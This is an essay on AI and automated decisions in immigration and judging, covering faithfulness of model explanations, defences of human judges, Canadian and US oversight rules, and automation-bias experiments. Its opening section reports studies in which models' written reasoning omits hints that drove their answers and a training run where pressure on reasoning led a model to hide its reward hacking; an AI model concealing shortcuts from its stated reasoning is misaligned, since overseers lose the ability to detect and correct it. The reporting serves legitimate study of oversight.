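Researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so detail was not a sign of honesty. Newer models may do better or worse, but the experiment shows that a plausible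 chain of reasoning can omit a decisive influence.

Training can make this worse. In October 2026 Google published Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* alongside the longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google had analysed a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the training process put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The concern was "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

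| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a similar run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate. This suggests that the pressure made the model hide its shortcuts.

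The run was small, and taking shortcuts is not the same as prejudice, but an immigration department could easily make a comparable mistake. If it penalised a model for writing that an applicant's nationality counted against her, the model might learn to omit nationality from its explanations while still using it to decide. Reviewers would no longer see nationality among the reasons and might think the problem was solved.

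Reasons let a court check whether the evidence and the law support a result, and a model's text can serve this purpose even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached that result. Reasons also let the person know what to correct, which an unfaithful explanation fails to do. Suppose a model gives the engineer's finances as the reason for refusing her, and she shows that it misread her bank statement. If something else drove the refusal, the model may produce a new explanation about her career, and she could rebut each explanation without changing the result.

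Human officers can do this too, as the stockings experiment suggests. But with a model, an investigator could correct the bank balance, leave everything else unchanged and run the application again several times. If the model kept rejecting the application after the investigator had corrected every fact it cited against the applicant, the stated reasons were probably not the real ones. Until an agency has run such tests, a language model's explanation is better treated as a draft argument than as an account of how the model decided.

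### Triage, recommendation and refusal

The argument is weakest against triage. If the invented tool only sorted applications, officers would quickly approve the 8,440 unflagged people and read the other 1,560 files. Approved applicants would have no refusal to contest. The 920 people whom the tool wrongly flagged would wait longer, but an officer would still consider their evidence. An opaque tool seems acceptable for triage if officers do not treat a flag as evidence and the agency checks whether some groups wait longer than others. Delay alone can be serious, however, so someone who may lose a job while waiting should be able to ask a person to look at the file sooner.

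A recommendation to refuse is more troubling, because the officer cannot know how much weight to give it. Rudin points out that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and that many judges may not know this. Conversely, an officer who sees a low bank balance and a high risk score may count the balance twice if the tool has already used it. An interpretable model that listed the facts behind its recommendation would largely prevent both mistakes, and the applicant could dispute those facts. If the agency insists on an opaque tool, officers could form a view before seeing its recommendation and reread the file if the two disagree.

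The argument succeeds against an opaque system that issues final refusals in high-stakes cases. Better average accuracy would not give the engineer a chance to answer, and a general description of the model would not tell her what to answer. Coglianese and Lehr suggest a delay between an algorithm's prediction and any loss of rights, so that people could request a hearing. That would meet much of the objection if whoever held the hearing could decide afresh and give reasons without relying on the score. The software's decision would then be provisional, and a person would make the final one in any contested case. People who did not request a hearing would still lose out if the prediction was wrong, as many did in Michigan.

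## What is said to be distinctively human in judging

If a person has to decide contested cases afresh, that person should add something that a better program could not. Defenders of human judges have suggested at least five things: hearing people and observing their demeanor, using discretion where the rules don't settle a case, showing mercy, answering for the decision, and living under the same law as the people they judge.

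Some claims about what is distinctively human in judging are about results. For example, if human judges spot lies better than software does, their rulings will be more accurate, but that advantage disappears once software does it better. Other claims are about what the state owes a person even when software would reach the same result, and more accurate software would not refute them.

### Hearing people and reading their manner

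Chief Justice John Roberts defended human judges in the U.S. Supreme Court's *2023 Year-End Report on the Federal Judiciary*. He wrote that judges assess a defendant's sincerity at sentencing, and that much can turn on "a shaking hand, a quivering voice, a change of inflection". He added that most people still trust humans more than machines to draw the right inferences from such clues.

Whether judges should rely on a witness's demeanour depends on how accurately people can detect lies from it. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined about 200 studies and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People with relevant professional experience did no better. Many of the studies used short recordings of strangers who had little at stake, so a judge who listens to someone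 for a day and has documents to compare may well do better. But most of that advantage would come from checking the story against the evidence. In *Faryna v. Chorny* (1952), British Columbia's Court of Appeal similarly warned judges not to rely on demeanour alone and told them to ask whether the story was probable in the circumstances.

Hearings may also matter as a form of respect. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought adjudication was distinctive because it lets the affected person take part by presenting proofs and arguments. Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, argues that legal procedure treats people as having their own view of how the law applies to them. On this account, the state owes someone a hearing even if nothing she says changes the outcome.

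It is less clear that the listener has to be human. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments on what Americans think. Participants read about a consumer's claim for a refund on a damaged camera, a bail decision or a sentence for manslaughter. The NCSC (2023), an American organisation that supports state courts, points out that the person lost in every story. The researchers varied whether the judge was a human or an algorithm, whether it held a hearing, and whether people could understand the decision.

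Participants rated the human judges as fairer, a difference the researchers call the "human-AI fairness gap" and one Roberts mentioned in his report. But a hearing raised the ratings of both algorithms and humans, and an algorithm that held a hearing or gave an understandable decision could seem as fair as a human who did not. In an exploratory analysis, beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap than doubts about whether a machine could understand the person's position. Much of the public's preference for human judges therefore seems to rest on expected results, and evidence that software was more accurate might weaken it.

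*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) is a larger sequel to the first study, and three of its five researchers worked on both. The researchers asked 7,651 people about decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Human review closed the gap even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among some others.

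This makes perceived fairness a poor guide to how well a procedure works, because a government could win public approval by hiring reviewers who do very little. But in some settings people do seem to notice how much humans are involved. In *Fair governance with humans and machines*, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Pascal Langenbach asked about policing, school admissions and the relocation of refugees. Participants rated machine predictions with a lot of human involvement fairest, and decisions by machines alone least fair. All these studies asked people about imaginary cases, and someone who has just lost a real one may feel differently.

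### Discretion where rules run out

Roberts contrasted judging with line calls in tennis. A ball either touched the line or did not, so cameras can replace line judges, but legal decisions often involve "gray areas". For instance, an appeal court may have to decide whether a trial judge abused her discretion or how the law should develop in a new field. He thought AI relies largely on existing information, which can inform such decisions but not make them. This last inference is weak, because human judges also work from existing statutes and precedents when they face a new question.

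The claim that humans bring something distinctive to judging is mainly about results, since it implies that they use discretion better. It is difficult to test because we cannot directly observe which judge was right. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, suggests evaluating a machine by the opinions it writes. If software regularly won opinion-writing competitions against human judges, and its operators could protect it from hacking, he thinks society should in principle accept it as a judge, even though its opinions would not come from human judgment.

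Volokh's test has the merit of treating people and machines alike. Lawyers mostly evaluate human judges by their opinions too, and the judge in *Mehrara* thought an immigration officer's private thoughts were barely relevant to a review of the officer's reasons. But a skilled writer can defend either side of a close case, so an eloquent defence of a poor decision might win the competition. A better test would also check whether irrelevant facts change the outcome.

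Eric Posner, a law professor, and Shivam Saran, a researcher, have run experiments of that kind and first circulated their results in 2025 (*Judge AI*, Posner and Saran 2026). They repeated a test that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had given to 31 American federal judges and later to 91 law students. In the test case, a military leader appealed his conviction for helping an army commit war crimes. The legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

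Some participants received a precedent that supported the conviction, and others received one that supported reversing it. Some read about a remorseful defendant who had joined a reconciliation commission after the war, and others about an unrepentant one who ridiculed the tribunal. Posner and Saran had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, decide each of the four versions 25 times. The differences they report between the groups imply these results:

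| Version of the case | GPT-4o upheld the conviction | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic defendant, precedent for conviction | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Unsympathetic defendant, precedent for conviction | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Sympathetic defendant, precedent for reversal | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic defendant, precedent for reversal | 72% | 88% | 61% |

Judges who had a precedent for conviction were much more lenient toward the remorseful man, though none mentioned sympathy in their written explanations. Each percentage comes from only a handful of judges, who had an hour to decide. Three of the 31 judges wrote reasons that supported the opposite result from the one they chose.

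Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o applied precedent correctly. That seems generous, because the model upheld the conviction in 76% of the runs in which the precedent favoured the defendant. Precedent affected its decisions, but it also seems to have been biased towards affirming the lower court, a possibility Posner and Saran acknowledge. Precedent affected the students' decisions more than the model's.

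The second experiment concerned a more ordinary dispute. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that 61 federal judges had decided in an earlier study. A woman was severely injured in a car accident while her friend was driving, and her damages for pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life came to $750,000. Kansas law would cap those damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law would not. Judges told to apply Wyoming's rule had to use the law of the state where the accident happened. Those told to apply South Dakota's looser standard had to use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The earlier study treated this as the state where both friends lived.

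GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, and the judges did so in 52% of their decisions. The judges were not noticeably kinder to the more sympathetic party, but they seem to have disliked the cap. They applied it in 31% of cases, though the expected answer was to apply it in 46%. Perhaps they thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation.

The 52% figure probably exaggerates the judges' mistakes. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer, since it lists several connections that a judge may weigh. One judge chose Kansas because the friends had rented the car and the woman had received all her treatment there. If each version of the case counts equally, the judges gave the expected answer about 77% of the time under the Wyoming rule and 45% under the South Dakota standard. Much of their apparent error therefore came under the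 standard, where the correct answer is open to dispute, although they also departed from Wyoming's clear rule nearly a quarter of the time.

Software can fail more uniformly than judges. GPT-4.1, an older model, gave the expected answer in every South Dakota case and missed it in every Wyoming case, apparently because it always chose the state where the friends lived. The judges disagreed with one another, as asylum judges do, so a litigant in a Wyoming case had a chance of getting a judge who applied the rule.

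Posner and Saran do not think that following the law more strictly makes GPT-4o a better judge. They point out that its decisions resembled the students', and that few people would want students to replace judges. This argument is not very strong, because experienced judges may be better than students at running a trial or testing evidence and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's charm. The defendant's later remorse should not have affected the narrow question of what prosecutors had to prove, although a judge might have thought it revealed something about his state of mind during the war.

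Some lawyers would welcome the stricter machine. *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (Kieffaber, 2026) argues that textualists, who think judges should follow the words of a statute, have to accept AI judges if they are consistent. Kieffaber imagines a new country where a language model applies the laws and can also tell people in advance whether something they plan to do is legal. This would help people who now pay lawyers for uncertain answers. It would help less with a standard like South Dakota's, where the legislature or the courts have deliberately left somebody a choice. The argument for a human then depends less on skill than on who should have the authority to choose.

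### Mercy

A judge shows mercy by declining to impose the full burden that the law allows. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that mercy is central to a humane legal system and cannot be automated, even in principle. They offer this as a reason to keep human judgment in some areas even if machines become better in every practical respect. Their argument is therefore about what the state owes people, and better results from machines would not refute it.

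A program could produce lenient outcomes, for example if a government set it to shorten the sentence of every defendant with young children. But that would be another rule, and the defendant would receive what the rule provided. Mercy in the stronger sense seems to require somebody who sees that the rule applies, has the power to enforce it, and relents because of the particular defendant's situation.

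In one variation on the war crimes experiment, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. Its opinions often mentioned the defendant's reconciliation work but treated it as irrelevant. When they told it to reason like a legal realist, someone who thinks judges do and should consider the consequences of a ruling, it produced policy arguments for the same result.

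This is weak evidence that software cannot be merciful, because the appeal was about guilt. Remorse is a good reason to shorten a sentence, but not to change the definition of a crime. Some newer models that could take in the whole case file, such as Meta's Llama 4 Scout, did favour the sympathetic defendant, so not every model behaved like GPT-4o. It is hard to say whether favouring him was mercy or a mistake, both for these models and for the human judges.

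Mercy is also hard to describe as something the state owes, because nobody has a right to it. At most, people have a right to put their case to someone with the power to grant it. Human mercy can also be unfair, because it may go to people the decision-maker finds likeable or familiar, and a defendant with young children but an unpleasant manner might prefer a strict rule.

### Answering for the decision

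In a lecture in April 2026, Posner gave a different reason for keeping human judges. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said of very close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Since a human's coin flip would be no more accurate, his reason is that the losing side is owed a person it can question and criticise. This responsibility may also improve rulings, because a judge who expects to defend a ruling has a reason to check it.

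Felsky and Eltis (2024) wrote *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* for the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges. The guidelines state that no judge may delegate decision-making to a law clerk, an assistant or a computer program, "regardless of their capabilities". Judges may use software to help with tasks such as research and editing. Tools that courts adopt must give understandable explanations, a requirement Felsky and Eltis compare to a judge's duty to give reasons. Eleven courts told Canadian Lawyer, a legal magazine, that the guidelines shape how their judges approach generative AI.

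In its *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Federal Court promised not to use AI in making judgments and orders without first consulting the public. The promise covers the court's reasons and its findings on the issues the parties raise. The court kept that promise when it revised the document in September 2025, and reported that AI now helps the specialists who translate its decisions. Judges and their clerks must verify any AI output they use.

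The Federal Court is therefore stricter with itself than it was with the immigration department in *Haghshenas*, where the judge thought it irrelevant whether AI had assembled some of an officer's input. Felsky and Eltis cite that ruling in a footnote, but mistakenly describe the case as a challenge to a decision made with generative AI. Courts have reasons to be stricter with themselves, because they have to stay independent of the government and of software companies, and their rulings bind people in later cases. But an applicant who never goes to court gets only the officer's decision, so these reasons do not explain why the officer should be free to pass the thinking to someone or something else.

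Surveys suggest that most federal judges in the United States use AI in some way. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, wrote openly about his use in 2024. His court had to decide whether "landscaping" in an insurance policy covered installing an in-ground trampoline, and he asked language models about the word's ordinary meaning. The answers did not decide the case. His separate opinion, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Suggests Courts Should Consider Using "AI-Powered Large Language Models"*, described how he had thought through the question, so readers could judge whether his method was sensible.

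Two other federal judges had to explain their chambers' use of AI after issuing decisions that contained errors. In July 2025 Julien Neals, in New Jersey, withdrew a ruling in a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. A lawyer had pointed out that it contained invented quotations and misreported the results of earlier cases. The same month Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. The first version named plaintiffs who were not in the case and quoted words that do not appear in the law.

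Both judges explained what had happened in letters that Senator Charles Grassley published in October. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for research against his instructions, and one of Wingate's clerks had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Each judge said the draft had gone out before the usual checks. Neals then put his ban on generative AI in writing. Wingate began requiring a second independent review of drafts, along with printed copies of the cases they cite.

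The office that administers the federal courts had already sent judges interim guidance on July 31. The guidance allows them to use AI but warns against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, and tells users to verify its output. It leaves detailed policies to individual courts. California required each of its courts to adopt a written policy by December 2025 unless the court banned generative AI.

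Neals and Wingate were fully responsible for their rulings. This did not prevent the mistakes, but it made them easier to correct because the lawyers and the senator had a particular person to ask. Somebody had to notice the mistakes first, though, and the lawyers knew the cases and the record well, just as Kémy Adé knew that she had never wired a control panel. Checking may become harder, since Felsky and Eltis concede that people may be unable to verify the output of future models.

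An organisation can also answer for a program, as the American government had to for ChatGPT's responses about humanities grants and Michigan did for its automated fraud findings. A claimant who mainly wants a correction or compensation may not need a human to have made the original decision, but she does need one if she wants the person who considered her evidence to explain why they thought it was weak.

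### Living under the same law

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that people in a democracy are owed judgment by others who are vulnerable to the same process and its effects. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft could one day be on trial for theft herself. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges only when it also has robot defendants. They think this reversibility of roles explains some central features of the criminal jury and is one of the best reasons to keep it.

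Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that this ideal serves further ends, which a system of AI judges might achieve in other ways. One such end is presumably restraint, since people who could face a punishment have a reason to keep it tolerable. Legislators who live under the law could provide some of that restraint when they set limits on a program's decisions. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that equality between judge and judged matters for its own sake, as well as for the restraint it produces. Evidence about how machines perform would not settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

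The ideal fits some human judges only loosely. A wealthy judge is unlikely to face eviction, although the law would allow it. In immigration, the roles often cannot be reversed, because a Canadian citizen can never need a Canadian work permit. An officer who once immigrated may remember what applying was like, and any officer can imagine being refused by another country, but this is sympathy rather than shared risk. If shared risk is essential to legitimate judgment, Canada's immigration decisions lacked it long before anyone used software.

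### How much of this a work permit officer provides

Most defences of human judges have courtrooms in mind. A work permit officer usually works alone and quickly from a file. Humanitarian applications and refugee claims give the decision-maker more to do:

| | Work permit | Humanitarian application | Refugee claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing the person | Usually only on paper | Usually only on paper, often at length | An oral hearing before any rejection on the merits |
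| Discretion | Some, for example over whether the person will leave | Very wide | Mainly judgments about credibility and risk |
| Mercy | Very little | The main purpose | None in principle, since a refugee has a right to protection |
| Someone to answer for it | An officer, usually through brief notes | An officer, through written reasons | A tribunal member who heard the claimant |
| Decision-maker faces the same law | No, if a citizen | No, if a citizen | No, if a citizen |

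Officers rarely meet work permit applicants, so reading an applicant's manner is almost irrelevant to the decision. Officers who doubt an applicant's honesty generally have to let the applicant respond, but they don't have to if they only find the evidence insufficient. A program that told every applicant the possible grounds for refusal and took the replies into account might therefore give many people more of a hearing than they get now. The 2022 experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that the public would value this, although a reply would be worthless if it could not change the result.

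Discretion is the main human element a work permit applicant could lose. The officer in Majid Haghshenas's case had to decide whether an elevator business would bring Canada a significant benefit, and no rule sets how many clients or how much warehouse space is enough. An officer who reads the plan properly can recognise an unusual case. But an officer who glances at a few columns and selects a stock paragraph, as seems to have happened in Kimia Khosravi's case, uses little of that discretion. Replacing that officer with a program would remove little that is distinctively human. The stronger objections to such a program are legal ones, about delegating the decision and giving reasons the applicant can contest.

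In humanitarian applications, compassion is part of the legal test. Jeyakannan Kanthasamy, a Tamil from Sri Lanka who came to Canada as a teenager, applied to stay on humanitarian grounds after his refugee claim failed. The officer who refused him accepted a psychologist's diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder but gave it little weight because Kanthasamy had not shown that he could not get treatment in Sri Lanka. In *Kanthasamy v. Canada* (2015), the Supreme Court of Canada set the refusal aside. It adopted an older description, under which such relief is meant for facts that would make a reasonable person feel "a desire to relieve the misfortunes of another".

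Software could learn to predict, perhaps quite accurately, when officers grant such relief. But its predictions would reflect the compassion of past officers, including its limits, and a person would still have to respond to misfortunes that did not appear in earlier files. This seems to be the best case for requiring a human decision-maker in immigration, even though the officer never meets the applicant and, as Mavis Baker found, may not be kind.

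Refugee claims come closest to the courtroom Roberts described. Until the 1980s, Canada could reject a claimant without a hearing before the people who decided the claim. In *Singh v. Minister of Employment and Immigration* (1985), the Supreme Court of Canada held that claimants were entitled to an oral hearing when their credibility was at stake. The tribunal may now accept some claims on paper, but it must hold a hearing before rejecting one on the merits.

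The weakness of demeanour evidence is especially serious here. Many claimants speak through an interpreter, often by video, about events that may have traumatised them, so hesitation or a lack of eye contact reveals very little. The hearing does give them a chance to explain an apparent contradiction before it becomes the reason for a refusal. A language model could also be used to question claimants about contradictions, and the questioning might be more patient than a tired tribunal member's. The case for a human at the hearing therefore rests mostly on what Canada owes someone it may send back to danger. Canada plausibly owes them, at the least, a person who has listened to the whole account and will put their name to the conclusion that it is untrue.

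## Whether a required human reviewer corrects the software

A tribunal member who has listened to a refugee claimant's whole account may notice that a summary of it is wrong. Most human checks on government software are less thorough. An official accepts or changes what a program has produced, often without opening the rest of the file. Governments often cite this review to reassure the public, but Canadian and American rules require it less often than applicants might expect.

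### Canada's statute and Directive

Canada's *Immigration and Refugee Protection Act* (2001) does not require a human to review automated decisions. Part 4.1, which Parliament added in 2015, allows the minister to use an automated system to make decisions under the Act. It also lets officers use such systems to make decisions and "to proceed with an examination". Part 4.1 treats approvals and refusals alike and sets no conditions about notice or explanations.

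The regulations require an examination before an officer decides on a work permit. If an applicant complained that nobody had examined her file, the government could reply that the Act lets an officer use software to examine it. She could answer that an officer still has to conduct the examination, but that answer would not help her if the minister had used the system directly. The common-law duty of fairness still applies because Part 4.1 does not exclude it. *Baker* and *Vavilov* therefore protect applicants from careless automation more than the immigration statute does. *Fair process* (2025), a thesis on automation in Canadian immigration, recommends adding procedural protections to the Act.

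The detailed rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds most federal departments. It covers technology that assists officials as well as technology that replaces them. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision.

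The score on a system's Algorithmic Impact Assessment puts it at one of four impact levels. The government last amended the Directive on June 24, 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The draft in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed these requirements:

| | Level I | Level II | Levels III and IV |
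|---|---|---|---|
| Likely impact | Little or none, brief | Moderate, short-term | High or very high, hard or impossible to reverse |
| Notice | A plain-language notice | A plain-language notice | A notice that also directs people to a published explanation |
| Explanation | A general account of the system | Also the main factors behind each refusal, and how officers used the output | The same as level II |
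| Human involvement | Software can decide alone, but staff check its quality and can override it | The same as level I | A human reviews the output and makes the final decision |

Some details may have changed before the amendment took effect, but the previous version also let software decide alone at levels I and II and required a human decision at levels III and IV. Whether the Directive guarantees an applicant a human decision therefore depends largely on the system's level.

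The Directive is government policy, not a statute. A department that broke the 2023 version faced internal consequences, and the draft removed the section on consequences. An applicant could probably cite the Directive as a promise about procedure under *Baker*. It is less clear that a court would set aside a refusal just because a department had chosen too low a level.

The Immigration and Refugee Board applies a stricter rule to refugee claims by banning AI in adjudicative work, which avoids the problem of a tribunal member relying too heavily on a program's answer.

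### A work permit refusal on the Canadian scale

Going by the descriptions of the levels, most work permit refusals belong at level II. In its 2023 assessment of the tools for people already in Canada, IRCC noted that refused applicants have 90 days to reapply and that it approves many people it has refused before. It expected some effects to last for months and a few to last longer. Level III would be easier to defend when a refusal ends someone's job and forces their family to leave.

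The scoring makes level III hard to reach. The current questionnaire, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. Level III starts at 51%, or about 86 points. A system with the worst possible answers in the impact section would get 52 points, or 31%, which is level II. To reach level III, it would need about 34 more points from questions about other things, such as the sensitivity of its data and the number of data sources.

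IRCC's work permit tools scored 52 points on an earlier version of the questionnaire. Their data accounted for 22 of those points. Four questions about effects on people's rights, dignity, health and finances accounted for only 4, because the department answered "little to no impact" to each.

The 2023 assessment gave these tools 32 points outside the impact section. If IRCC replaced them with a program that could refuse people, and the program scored the same 32 points plus the maximum 52 for impact, its total would be 84 out of 169 on the current scale. That is just under 50%, so the program would still be at level II. The comparison is rough because the questions have changed, but it suggests that a program could refuse work permits without the Directive requiring a human decision.

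The instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer to a question when they do not know the answer. A department that has never studied whether its system harms people may therefore get a lower score than one that has looked and found a problem. IRCC's *Inquiry of Ministry* (2023) lists seven immigration systems, including the fraud detection tool, all at level II.

If a work permit refusal were at level II, the department would still have to notify applicants that it used an automated system and have at least one qualified expert review the system. It would also have to explain each refusal, including how the system reached its output. Fatemah Mehrara got less information than this about Chinook. At level III, an officer would also have to make the final decision, and the department's most senior public servant would have to approve the system.

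Officers now make all refusals because IRCC has chosen this arrangement. A future government could probably change that policy without asking Parliament.

### The American memorandum

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending and management, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Under the memorandum, an AI system is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on people's rights or safety. The memorandum has no equivalent of the four Canadian levels.

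Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the people who operate it. They must also provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. The Biden administration's 2024 memorandum, which this one replaced, went further by generally requiring agencies to notify people negatively affected by AI and, where practicable, to let them opt out and have a human decide instead.

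A program that recommended denying someone permission to work would presumably be high-impact. But an agency might argue that an officer's own reading of the file was the principal basis for the denial. It could then cite the officer's involvement as a reason not to apply the safeguards, including those meant to make the officer's review effective.

Agencies had a year, until April 3, 2026, to make their existing high-impact systems comply or stop using them. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory, published in January 2026, listed the face recognition app Mobile Fortify as high-impact. Immigration agents were already using the app, although Immigration and Customs Enforcement had not finished its impact assessment. The deadline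 for compliance had not yet passed.

Another memorandum, M-26-04, followed in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procurement policies for language models. It mainly concerns whether the models are truthful and politically neutral, and it did not change the rules on human oversight.

Neither memorandum covers state agencies' own systems, so neither would have protected the people Michigan wrongly accused of fraud or those whose care Idaho and Arkansas cut.

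### Experiments with officials, doctors and judges

Before a Canadian employer can hire a foreigner for many jobs, Employment and Social Development Canada (ESDC) must assess the effect on the labour market. Its officers now receive an AI-generated report on the employer's address, the wage it is offering and any compliance problems. According to ESDC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2025), officers must still examine all the relevant information independently. But the department gives them the report to help them find the key facts quickly, and an officer who trusted it would have little reason to check each one.

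The best-known experiments on public officials did not find automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, despite its reputation for being universal. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked people in the Netherlands to decide, in an imaginary case, whether to renew teachers' contracts. Participants saw a prediction of each teacher's performance along with other evidence that conflicted with it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

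The first study had 605 participants, the second 904 and the third, made up of civil servants, 1,345. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the studies. In the second study, though, they were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. A reviewer who does this might correct a program's mistakes about people he likes but not its mistakes about others.

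The civil servants did not show selective adherence. They took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had falsely accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but officials may become less alert as memory of it fades.

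These results show that people trusted a machine no more than an expert, but they may trust both too much. Lorenz, the junior officer in *Baker*, was human, and Caden still signed the refusal. To test whether reviewers catch mistakes, an experimenter has to give them advice known to be wrong.

Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) highlights a 2023 experiment of this kind. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct. Of the next 40, the researchers had made 12 wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right answer:

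| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the software's suggestion was right, but very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to be right when it was wrong. An agency that measured its staff only on ordinary cases would miss this difference and might conclude that it could replace its experienced reviewers with cheaper ones.

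Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, did not simply follow their software when deciding whether to release arrested people on a signed promise to return or require cash bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Kosuke Imai and colleagues, 2023) reports on a randomised trial of 1,891 cases. In only about half of them, the judge saw scores from the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that uses nine facts about a person's age, charges and record to predict missed court dates and new crimes. Seeing the scores had little overall effect on the judges' decisions.

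*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), by Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues, compares judges' decisions with the tool's recommendations. Judges who saw the recommendation chose the kind of bail it called for in about 75% of cases, compared with about 70% for judges who did not see it. The tool therefore seems to have changed few decisions, and it did not make them detectably more accurate. The tool alone would have done worse than the judges.

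An immigration officer working alone from a spreadsheet has fewer reasons to resist a bad recommendation from the software than a judge at a bail hearing, who can hear from the prosecution and the defence and whose decision the lawyers can see.

Reviewers can also make decisions worse than good software would make alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people alone were better than the software, and to do worse than the software alone when the software was better. A human check is therefore most promising where the person has useful information that the program lacks, as an officer might after reading an unusual business plan.

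### Reviewing what a language model wrote

Reviewers may find it harder to reject a confidently worded paragraph from a language model than a score of 7 out of 10, which offers little to persuade them.

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested this on 44 doctors in Pakistan in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

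Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 85% on average, while those given the altered set scored 73%. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Three of the six recommendations in the altered set were sound, so the errors probably lowered scores on the other three cases by more than the average suggests. The group was small, but the result is a bad sign for agencies that plan to deal with automation bias mainly through training. IRCC relies partly on training for its work permit tools.

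In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave more than 1,300 people reasoning puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to answer correctly or incorrectly. In the first of three experiments, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong, compared with people who had no chatbot. The pattern persisted when participants received immediate feedback and were paid for correct answers.

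Immigration officers get much less feedback than these participants did. An officer who wrongly refuses someone usually never finds out, and even if the person successfully challenges the refusal in court, the file goes to a different officer.

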